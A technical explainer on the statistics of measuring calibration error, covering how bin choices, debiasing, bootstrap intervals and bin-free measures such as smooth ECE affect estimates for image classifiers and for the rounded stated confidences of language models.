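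Without some assumption of this kind, no method can measure the error reliably, however much data there is. For example, a model's confidences might all be close to 0.5 and never repeat. If every answer is a coin toss, the model is calibrated. If a coin toss instead settled beforehand whether the answer at each exact confidence is always right or always wrong, the mean squared gap is 0.25. The test data look the same in both cases because no confidence repeats, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them. Chatterjee and Barber give this limit for confidences around 0.5.

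### Platt scaling on ImageNet

Kumar and colleagues tested how much calibration error is missed after Platt scaling when it is measured with the usual 15 bins. They used VGG16, an image classifier that correctly labelled 64.3% of the 50,000 photographs in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They used 20,000 of the photographs to fit the Platt curve, 5,000 to set the edges of equal-count bins, and 25,000 to measure the error.

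Their main measure is the square root of the average squared gap across the bins, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins, a statistically significant difference. ECE on ImageNet also rose with the number of bins, for both equal-count and equal-width bins.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the squared measure also rose with the number of bins, but the ECE results were inconclusive. Only 8,000 pictures were available for measuring, and there was little error to find because the network was right 93.1% of the time.

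The experiment shows that a published error of 0.02 for a Platt-scaled classifier may understate the true error by half. It does not show that Platt scaling harmed the network, because wide bins can hide error both before and after a correction.

### Small bins and noise

The lower bound assumes unlimited data. With a limited test set, small bins can instead make the measured error too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers confidences very close to 0.5. In a bin of 100 answers, about 50 should be right, but by chance the actual number differs from 50 by about 4 on average, a gap of 4 percentage points. Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, the gaps in different bins do not cancel.

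| Equal-count bins | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per bin | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Expected ECE | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The true error is practically 0 in every column. As long as the bins are not too small, the expected ECE of a calibrated model with confidences near p is about

0.8 × √(p × (1 − p) × B / n)

for B bins and n answers. Four times as many bins double it, and four times as many answers halve it.

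Roelofs and colleagues found the same effect with realistic confidences. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences were distributed like those of ResNet-110, another image network, on CIFAR-10. In a million simulated test sets of 200 images, the error measured with 15 equal-width bins was systematically well above zero. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because their true error is 0 and the measured error cannot be lower than that. Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins. Image classifiers are often very confident, so most answers fall into the top equal-width bin, leaving few in the lower bins.

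Because measured error grows with the number of bins, it can lead a developer to choose the wrong correction. Roelofs and colleagues used the 15-bin measure to choose between histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling for ten image classifiers. The choice matched the one given by their best estimate of the true error for only three of the classifiers. In another simulation, detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500 answers the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably.

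In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested a range of calibration measures on 176 classifiers for tabular data. They replaced the real outcomes with random ones drawn from known probabilities, so that they would know the true error. Most of the measures whose bins or curves were set on the same answers used for evaluation overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of the trials. The upward bias is strongest for well-calibrated classifiers, and many of these were well calibrated to begin with.

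With 25,000 ImageNet test images and an accuracy of 64.3%, noise alone could raise an uncorrected estimate from 0.02 to 0.04 only if the evaluator added about 130 bins or more. If the estimate doubles with a few dozen bins, most of the increase must be real miscalibration rather than noise.

### The debiased estimator and bootstrap intervals

A rise in measured error with more bins can therefore come from hidden error, from noise or from both. The noise can be estimated and subtracted. In a bin with n_b answers and a true accuracy of a, chance adds a(1 − a)/n_b to the squared gap on average. The debiased estimator, which comes from meteorology, estimates this amount from the observed accuracy â and removes it:

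debiased squared error = Σ (n_b / N) × [(â − mean confidence)² − â(1 − â)/(n_b − 1)]

If a bin holds ten answers with a mean confidence of 0.5 and seven are right, the squared gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.040. Subtracting the correction of 0.023 leaves 0.017. If five are right, the squared gap is 0 and the correction is 0.028, so the result is −0.028. Negative values are necessary because without them the average over many bins of a calibrated model could not be 0.

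The next table gives the expected squared error for two models, each with 1,000 answers split into equal-count bins. One is the calibrated model with confidences near 0.5. In the other, half the answers have confidences near 0.6 and an accuracy of 80%, and the other half have confidences near 0.8 and an accuracy of 60%.

| Bins | Calibrated, uncorrected | Calibrated, debiased | Two groups, uncorrected | Two groups, debiased |
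|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0404 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0420 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.0250 | 0 | 0.0600 | 0.04 |

Both uncorrected estimates rise with the number of bins. After the correction, only the second model's real error remains. The correction removes noise, but it cannot recover error that has cancelled out within a bin, as the first row shows.

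Debiasing also reduces the amount of test data needed. Kumar and colleagues prove that, to estimate a binned model's squared calibration error to within 50%, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of test examples roughly proportional to B, the number of bins, while the debiased one needs a number roughly proportional to √B. Going from 10 to 1,000 bins takes about 100 times as many examples without the correction and about ten times as many with it. The correction removes the error that every bin adds in the same direction, and the remaining errors go both ways and partly cancel. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 bins, the debiased estimates were much closer to the value from the full test set. With ten bins, neither estimator was clearly better, although the debiased one avoided very bad estimates.

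The noise in ECE has no equally simple formula because ECE uses absolute gaps, so Kumar and colleagues simulate it. They draw new accuracies for each bin from a normal distribution centered on the observed accuracy, compute how much the ECE rises on average, and subtract that rise from the original ECE. This worked well on both image sets, but they have no proof for it.

Even a debiased estimate varies from one test set to another, and a bootstrap interval measures this variation. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, recomputes the error, and repeats this many times. Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 draws for their 90% intervals on ImageNet. If the estimates for 15 bins and for finer bins differ by much more than this variation, chance in the selection of test images probably does not explain the difference.

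The bootstrap adds to the upward bias, because redrawing the answers adds more noise to the data. For the calibrated model with 100 bins, the uncorrected squared error is 0.025 on the original answers and about 0.048 on the redrawn ones, so an interval taken directly from the redrawn values can exclude the true error of 0. It is safer to centre the interval on the debiased estimate and use the bootstrap only for the spread.

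### The cube-root rule

An evaluator who uses ordinary ECE needs enough bins to limit cancellation and few enough to limit noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a limit on the sum of the two errors. For equal-width bins, the measured ECE differs from the true one on average by at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2 × B × log(2) / n)

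The first term is for cancellation and falls as bins get narrower. The second is for noise and rises with the number of bins. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives

B = (2 × (1 + L))^(2/3) × (n / (2 × log(2)))^(1/3)

so the best number of bins grows with the cube root of n. Eight times as many test answers justify twice as many bins, and they halve the limit on the error. Equal-count bins lead to the same rate.

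The derivation covers problems with two outcomes and assumes that scores are continuous, with no value occurring repeatedly. It also assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, so that if two confidences differ by d, their accuracies differ by at most L × d. The number of bins depends on L, which nobody knows in advance. For n = 25,000, the cube root is 29, but the formula gives 66 bins if L = 1 and 122 if L = 4. With 66 bins and L = 1, the derivation guarantees only that the measured ECE is within 0.09 of the true ECE on average, and many classifiers have a total ECE smaller than that. The rule is therefore more useful for scaling a number of bins up or down as n changes than for choosing one.

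Chatterjee and Barber used simulated data to compare four rules for choosing the number of bins for n answers: 10, n^(1/3), √n and n/20. Ten bins missed much of the error when accuracy rose and fell many times along the confidence scale. The n/20 rule always puts 20 answers in a bin, so its noise doesn't shrink as the test set grows. For a calibrated model with evenly spread confidences, the squared error it measures is expected to be about 1/120, equivalent to a typical gap of 9 points between confidence and accuracy. The cube-root and square-root rules approached the true error as the test set grew, but they needed far more data when the accuracy curve was complicated. The cube-root rule was still noticeably off for two of the four real models tested, which classify product reviews as positive or negative.

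With a debiased estimator, it makes sense to use more bins, because cancellation becomes the main source of bias. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that if accuracy changes smoothly in the sense above, the upper limit on this bias in the squared error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of bins, so doubling the number of bins cuts the limit to a quarter.

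Kumar and colleagues point out that estimating mutual information poses the same problem. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it is 0 if they are independent. A simple way to estimate it for two continuous variables is to divide each into bins and count how often each combination of bins occurs. Wide bins can hide a relationship, but narrowing them makes noise look like one. With 1,000 pairs of independent values, a standard approximation gives an expected estimate of 0.04 on a 10-by-10 grid and about 0.2 on a 20-by-20 grid (in natural-log units), although the true value is 0.

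### Histogram binning and the scaling-binning calibrator

Another way to avoid hidden error is to make the bins part of the correction. The corrected model then has a limited number of distinct outputs, as with isotonic regression, and an evaluator can compare each output directly with the accuracy of the answers that received it.

Histogram binning, which dates from 2001, divides the calibration set into bins, usually with equal numbers of examples, and replaces each new score with the accuracy in its bin. These accuracies are noisy when each bin holds few examples. With 1,000 labelled examples and 100 bins, each accuracy is estimated from ten outcomes, and if a bin's true accuracy is 0.72, the standard error is 14 percentage points. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) describes a trade-off in which more bins raise the upper bound on calibration error but preserve more of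 the differences between predictions.

The scaling-binning calibrator of Kumar and colleagues puts Platt scaling first:

1. Fit a curve, such as Platt's sigmoid, to the first part of the calibration set. They minimise squared error here rather than log loss.
2. Apply the curve to the second part and choose bins that each contain the same number of corrected probabilities.
3. Apply the curve to the third part and compute the average corrected probability in each bin. Every new answer in that bin gets this average.

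Suppose five examples in a bin have corrected probabilities of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74, and four of the five answers are right. Histogram binning would output 0.80 and scaling-binning 0.72. One more wrong answer would lower the histogram binning output to 0.60, but would change the scaling-binning output only slightly, through its effect on the fitted curve. Kumar and colleagues split the data into three parts for their proofs, but got better results in practice by using all of it for every step.

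The table shows how the number of labels needed for a calibration error of ε grows, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column illustrates only the proportions, not actual sample sizes.

| Method | Labels needed | B = 100, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 1/ε² | 2,500 |
| Histogram binning | B/ε² | 250,000 |
| Scaling-binning | B + 1/ε² | 2,600 |

For Platt scaling and scaling-binning, this works only if the sigmoid has about the right shape. Scaling-binning is guaranteed a squared calibration error of at most twice that of the best possible sigmoid, plus ε². If the shape is wrong, more labels will not help, but an evaluator can measure the remaining error and try another curve.

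Binning sometimes even improves on the curve. In one simulation, the true probabilities were randomly 2 points above or below a sigmoid. With ten bins and 3,000 labels, scaling-binning had about a fifth of the squared calibration error of the sigmoid alone. The deviations above and below the sigmoid really cancel here, because all answers in a bin receive the same probability, which matches their average accuracy.

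As with isotonic regression, the drawback is that answers in the same bin become ties. This raises the Brier score only slightly when there are many bins. If the corrected probabilities are accurate and spread evenly over a bin 0.05 wide, replacing them with their average adds 0.0002.

Kumar and colleagues compared scaling-binning with histogram binning on real images, using 1,000 labels. With 100 bins per class on CIFAR-10, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error, averaged over the classes. For the top answer on ImageNet, its error was nearly five times lower with 100 bins and about the same with one or five. For the top answer on CIFAR-10, histogram binning was better with few bins, and scaling-binning was better with more than 30.

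In these comparisons, the researchers took the 1,000 labelled images for fitting from the same set they later used for testing. When they tried separate sets on CIFAR-10, the results changed a lot depending on which 1,000 images they used for fitting. They therefore repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the results. Averaging makes the comparison between the methods fairer but is a weaker guide to what a developer with a single calibration set can expect.

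The choice of estimator also affects how many bins a developer can safely use. In a further test on CIFAR-10, the researchers looked for a version of scaling-binning with a calibration error below 0.015, using a 90% upper limit from the bootstrap. When they measured the error with the debiased estimator, a model with 100 bins met this requirement. With the uncorrected estimator, they could use only 15 bins, and the resulting model had a 13% higher mean squared error than the one with 100.

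## Rounded confidence from language models: how to check the choice of bins

A language model that writes its confidence as text repeats a few round numbers hundreds of times, whereas an image classifier gives nearly every picture its own probability. Wide bins can hide error and small bins add noise for both, but with rounded confidence, shifting a bin's edge slightly can also move a third of all answers into another bin.

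Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured this rounding by asking six models to state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA and a set of school mathematics problems. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and the three most common values covered 78 to 92% of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers and got 79% of those right. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42.1% and got 85% of those right.

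### Edges that fall on round numbers

Suppose a model states three values, 100 times each:

| Stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy minus confidence | 0 | +0.04 | −0.07 |

With ten bins, each 0.1 wide and including its upper edge, the 0.90 answers are alone in their bin, and the 0.95 and 1.00 answers share the top bin, which has a mean confidence of 0.975 and an accuracy of 0.96. The ECE is therefore 2/3 × 0.015 = 0.010. Twenty equal-width bins separate all three values, and the ECE is (0 + 0.04 + 0.07)/3 = 0.037.

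The result also depends on which bin includes a value exactly on an edge. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) defines bins that include their upper edge, while *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) uses bins that include their lower edge. With lower edges included, twenty bins put 0.95 and 1.00 in the same bin, and the ECE is 0.010 again.

Floating-point rounding can make a program misapply even a fixed rule. In double precision, 19 × 0.05 comes out slightly above 0.95. A program that calculates its edges this way and includes the lower edge in each bin therefore puts 0.95 in the bin below, with 0.90. The errors at 0.95 and 1.00 no longer cancel, and the ECE returns to 0.037.

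Giving each stated value its own bin avoids all of this. There are no edges to place, and errors at different confidences can't cancel because all answers in a bin have the same confidence. In the example, this gives 0.037.

The drawback is that rare values add noise. On MMLU, LLaMA-4-Maverick produced 30 different confidence values, and the 27 least common accounted for 23.5% of 1,000 answers, an average of about nine each. If a model is right on 80% of such answers, chance alone can raise the ECE by up to about 0.025. Pooling rare values with their neighbours reduces this noise, as long as the evaluator sets the pooling rule in advance.

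Bins can also make a correction look better than it is. Suppose a developer fits Platt scaling to the log-odds of the confidences for the 300 answers above, after lowering 1.00 to 0.995 because the log-odds of 1 are infinite. Accuracy hardly rises with confidence, so the fitted curve is almost flat and the three values become 0.938, 0.939 and 0.942. All three fall into one of the twenty bins, where the average confidence matches the accuracy of 0.94, and the ECE drops from 0.037 to 0. With one bin per value, it drops only to 0.034. The Brier score supports the second figure, because it falls only from 0.0572 to 0.0564, the same score as giving every answer the base rate.

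### What changing the scale did

Dai and Wang varied the number of bins from 5 to 50 for GPT-5.2 on MMLU and reported a difference of up to about 13% in ECE between 10 and 20 bins. But their table shows a 24% increase, from 0.082 with 10 bins to 0.102 with 20. LLaMA-4-Maverick's ECE rose from 0.115 to 0.145.

When they also changed the scale, asking for a number from 0 to 20 instead, GPT-5.2's ECE with ten bins fell from 0.082 to 0.051. The 0–20 scale had the lowest ECE with 10, 15 and 20 bins, a 0–50 scale came next, and the 0–100 scale had the highest. They conclude that their findings are robust to the number of bins.

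The type of bin matters more. The next table compares the two scales on MMLU with ten bins of each type. (The equal-width figure for GPT-5.2 on the 0–20 scale is 0.054 here and 0.051 in the comparison of bin counts.)

| Model | Bins | 0–100 scale | 0–20 scale | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Equal-width | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Equal-count | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal-width | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.033 |
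| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal-count | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.003 |

The 0–20 scale still has the lower ECE with equal-count bins, but its advantage is about nine tenths smaller than with equal-width bins. One likely reason is that equal-count bins group rare values together. On the 0–100 scale, GPT-5.2's three most common values covered 83% of its MMLU answers, so ten equal-count bins put the other 20 values into about two bins, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Equal-width bins keep more of these values apart, which reveals more error but also adds noise. These ECE figures alone are weak evidence that the narrower scale made GPT-5.2 much better calibrated.

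Dai and Wang rely mainly on another measure, meta-d′, which comes from psychology and describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They divide it by a measure of task performance, so that 1 means the confidence captures all the available information. All seven models in this test had significantly better ratios on the 0–20 scale than on 0–100, with GPT-5.2 improving from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. But to calculate meta-d′, they needed a cut between high and low confidence, and they placed it at 0.90 or 0.95, two of the values the models stated most often. AUROC would be a useful check because it needs no such cut.

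Other changes to the scale did not help. A 0–5 scale gave the lowest meta-d′ for every model. On a 60–100 scale, the models' confidence ratings clustered even closer to the top, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69. On a 0–73 scale, 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings were still multiples of five, compared with 94% on the standard scale. On a 3–38 scale, 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings fell outside the limits.

A 0–20 scale also makes it more important which bin includes a value on a shared edge. After division by 20, every value is a multiple of 0.05 and lies exactly on an edge of twenty equal-width bins. If the bins include their upper edge, each value above 0.05 gets its own bin, whereas if they include their lower edge, 0.95 and 1.00 share a bin.

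### Equal-count bins and the monotonic sweep

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, recommended equal-count bins, which they call adaptive. Their measure sorts the probabilities for each class, cuts them into R groups of equal size, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over all K classes and all groups:

adaptive calibration error = (1 / (K × R)) × Σ |accuracy − mean confidence|

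The evaluator still has to choose the number of bins, R. One study ranked eight corrections of an image classifier with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.59 for measures with equal-count bins and 0.37 for measures with equal-width bins, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Rankings were more stable with equal-count bins, but the top-ranked correction could still change with the number of bins.

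HELM, a broad benchmark of language models that Stanford researchers published in 2022, used ten equal-count bins for its main calibration measure. Its confidences came from token probabilities, which rarely repeat exactly. Stated confidences often repeat, so the bins can't be equal unless identical values are split between them. If 42% of the answers have a confidence of 0.95, that one value takes up at least four of ten equal-count bins. Some programs split the tied answers by their order in the file, which adds noise, and others keep them together, which makes the bins unequal.

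The monotonic sweep of Roelofs and colleagues chooses the number of equal-count bins automatically. It starts with two bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then goes back to the previous number. In the example with 300 answers, two bins split the 0.95 answers in half. If both halves are equally accurate, the bins have accuracies of 0.93 and 0.95, so the sweep continues. Three bins have accuracies of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.93. Because accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.93, the sweep goes back to two bins, which give an ECE of 0.023.

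On simulated data resembling the output of real image classifiers, the sweep had about 30% less average bias than the debiased estimator, which subtracts the expected noise. The sweep also picked the right correction for seven of ten classifiers, while the usual 15 bins did so for three. The debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models.

The sweep replaces the choice of bin count with the assumption that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues' argument for this assumption does not cover confidence that a language model writes as a number in text. If a model often writes 100 out of habit, its answers at 100 may really be less accurate than those at 95, and the sweep would treat this drop as noise.

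### Measures without bins

Kernel estimators replace bins with weighted averages. To estimate the accuracy at a confidence t, they average the outcomes y of all answers and give more weight to those with a confidence c close to t:

accuracy(t) = Σ K(t, cᵢ) × yᵢ / Σ K(t, cᵢ)

The kernel K is often a bell curve, and its width, called the bandwidth, replaces the bin count. If the bandwidth is too large, errors in opposite directions cancel, as they do in a wide bin. If it is too small, each estimate depends on only a few answers.

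Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, smooth the errors y − c instead of the outcomes:

smoothed error = ∫ |(1/n) × Σ K(t, cᵢ) × (yᵢ − cᵢ)| dt

Their kernel is a bell curve that reflects at 0 and 1, so that no weight falls outside the scale. A larger bandwidth never increases this smoothed error. It is therefore possible to search for the bandwidth that equals the resulting error, and, as Lane explains, a binary search finds it quickly. That value is the smooth ECE, and the user has nothing left to set. For the 300 answers in the example:

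| Bandwidth | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed error | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.012 |

The smooth ECE is 0.024, lower than the ordinary ECE of 0.037, because the errors at the nearby values 0.95 and 1.00 partly cancel. Smooth ECE is meant to reflect how far the confidences are from a calibrated set. Here, changing both values to 0.96 would make the model calibrated and would move the confidences by only 0.017 on average. Small changes in the confidences change smooth ECE only slightly, but they can make binned ECE jump. If the model stated 0.951 instead of 0.95, the ECE with twenty bins that include their upper edge would fall from 0.037 to 0.010.

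Lane points out that another measure, also called smooth ECE, uses a fixed bandwidth of 0.01, so researchers should specify which one they used. Nakkiran and colleagues fixed the bandwidth at 0.05 for their reliability diagrams of language models. In the example, that bandwidth would hide about two thirds of the error.

A common way to choose the bandwidth is to maximise the likelihood of the observed confidences. Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, show that this tends to make the bandwidth too small, so the estimated accuracy depends too much on chance variation among a few neighbouring answers and the measured error is too high. In the extreme case where confidences are rounded and every stated value occurs at least twice, the likelihood grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks to zero, and the estimator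 in effect uses one bin per value.

Zhou and colleagues choose the bandwidth by comparing Brier scores instead. An estimated accuracy R at confidence c implies an expected Brier score of

(R − c)² + R × (1 − R)

They compute this for every answer, leaving that answer out when they estimate R, and pick the bandwidth whose implied scores are closest to the actual scores, (y − c)². Noise in R makes the first term, the calibration error, too high and the second term too low by the same amount. The R² parts cancel in the sum, so noise does not bias it. In their experiments on several networks and datasets, choosing the bandwidth this way gave better estimates than choosing it by maximum likelihood.

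A measure without bins can still be inaccurate. Roelofs and colleagues tested an earlier kernel estimator that had the least bias of all their measures for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones. They attribute the large bias to the estimator's kernel and its rule for choosing the bandwidth.

### A checking procedure

An evaluator should fix the main measure before seeing any results, including the number and type of bins and the rule for values on an edge. Otherwise, someone comparing several corrections could try many bin counts and report the one that favours their own method. For stated confidence, one bin per value is a good default, with a rule for sparse values such as merging any value with fewer than 20 answers with the nearest one.

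The next step is to recompute the ECE with a wide range of bin counts, such as 5 to 50, using both equal-width and equal-count bins. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, did part of this for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. With 20, 30, 40 and 50 equal-width bins, the ECE changed little and the ranking of the corrections stayed the same on street scenes, aerial photographs and brain scans. They did not try fewer than 20 bins for the ECE. Their data also suit binning much better than stated confidence does, because each image has a huge number of pixels with finely graded probabilities.

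They also used a measure that weights every non-empty bin equally, however few pixels it contains. Its values depended more on the number of bins, because extra bins often contain very few pixels, but the ranking was again stable.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) includes a check with both types of bins, for two corrections of Laya's confidence scores. The figures are averages over groups of test items:

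| Bins | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width | 0.133 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.143 | 0.108 | 0.073 |
| 20 equal-width | 0.156 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| 10 equal-count | 0.141 | 0.105 | 0.091 |

The order is the same in every row, so the choice of bins does not change which correction is best. It does change the size of the difference. Temperature scaling beats isotonic regression by 0.035 with ten equal-width bins and by 0.014 with ten equal-count bins. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which estimates the confidence of AI agents, reports that its method had the lowest or joint lowest ECE with 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20 bins of both types, except on a software benchmark with five equal-width bins, where the difference was 0.01.

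A report should show how many answers each bin contains. For stated confidence, a table of 15 to 28 values, with the count and accuracy for each, fits on half a page and shows whether one value dominates the ECE. Smoothed diagrams need the same information. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smoothed diagrams made it hard to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression unless they also showed how sharp the predictions were.

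Bootstrap intervals then show how much the result depends on the particular test answers. To compare two corrections, the evaluator should apply both to each resampled test set and compute the difference. Kirscher and colleagues compared two versions of matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling to many classes, on images of street scenes. The two versions had ECEs of 0.045 (95% interval 0.037 to 0.055) and 0.034 (0.031 to 0.038). These intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference, 0.003 to 0.023, excludes zero because much of the variation affects both versions equally and cancels out. Kirscher and colleagues resampled whole images instead of pixels, because neighbouring pixels are not independent. Similarly, when a language model test includes several answers to each question, the evaluator should resample whole questions.

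A simulation shows what ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated model. The evaluator keeps the stated confidences, draws new outcomes at random so that an answer with confidence 0.90 has a 0.90 probability of being right, and measures the ECE with the same bins. The evaluator repeats these steps, say, 1,000 times. For the 300 answers in the example, the simulated ECE averages about 0.014 with both ten and twenty bins and is rarely above 0.03. The ten-bin result of 0.010 therefore looks like perfect calibration, while the twenty-bin result of 0.037 does not. The model is in fact miscalibrated, because it was wrong seven times at a confidence of 1.00, where a calibrated model would never be wrong.

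The last step is to report the Brier score or log loss beside the ECE, since neither needs bins. The Brier score needs no cap on the confidence, but log loss does when a model states 100, because a single error there makes it infinite. The choice of cap changes the result. In the example, log loss is 0.260 with a cap of 0.995 and 0.297 with a cap of 0.999.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why a second measure is necessary. It compares three sources of confidence on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. The sources include a probe, which is a classifier that reads a model's internal state, and agreement among ten sampled answers.

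| Confidence | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after correction | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

With ten bins, stated confidence and the probe have nearly the same ECE, while with 15 bins stated confidence has a clearly lower one. The order by ECE is the same in both columns, so comparing bin counts alone would favour stated confidence. The Brier score reverses the order. Stated confidence has a low ECE because it stays close to the base rate, and in nine of the ten test settings it never rose above 0.50 after correction. It is therefore the least useful of the three for finding the right answers.

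What to conclude depends on how the results change:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The ECE and the order of methods hardly change | The choice of bins does not explain the result. Report the main figure with its range. |
| The ECE changes but the order does not | The evidence supports which method is better calibrated, but not by how much. |
| The order changes | The ECE does not settle which method is better. Compare Brier scores, with an interval for the difference. |
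| The ECE rises with more bins, and so does that of the simulated calibrated model | At least part of the rise is noise. Use the debiased estimator or collect more answers. |
| The ECE rises with more bins, but the simulated one does not | The wider bins were hiding error. Rely on the finer ones. |
| The ECE is within the simulated range for all bins | The test found no miscalibration. With a few hundred answers, it could easily have missed some. |
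| One method has the lower ECE and another the lower Brier score | The first may be better calibrated but separate right answers from wrong ones less well. Compare AUROC or coverage. |

An ECE that is stable across choices of bins does not rule out other faults in the data. The study of Laya used labels written by a language model, so it also computed the ECE on only the 1,028 of 1,065 items where a second model agreed with the label. On these items, the ECE was 0.138 before correction and 0.070 after, close to the 0.143 and 0.073 for all items.

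### Other measures that use bins

The same check applies to any measure that sorts continuous values into bins. One example is the split of the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For the 300 answers, the parts depend on the bins while the score itself does not:

| Bins | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Sum of the parts | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
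| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0564 | 0.0558 | 0.0572 |
| 20 | 0.0022 | 0.0014 | 0.0564 | 0.0572 | 0.0572 |

With ten bins, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty does not equal the actual Brier score, which is a sign that the bins group different confidences together.

For mutual information, the simulation's baseline should instead come from shuffling the values of one variable. This removes any real relationship but keeps both sets of values, rounded or not. If the estimate from the real data is no higher than the estimates from shuffled data with the same number of bins, the data give no evidence of a relationship.
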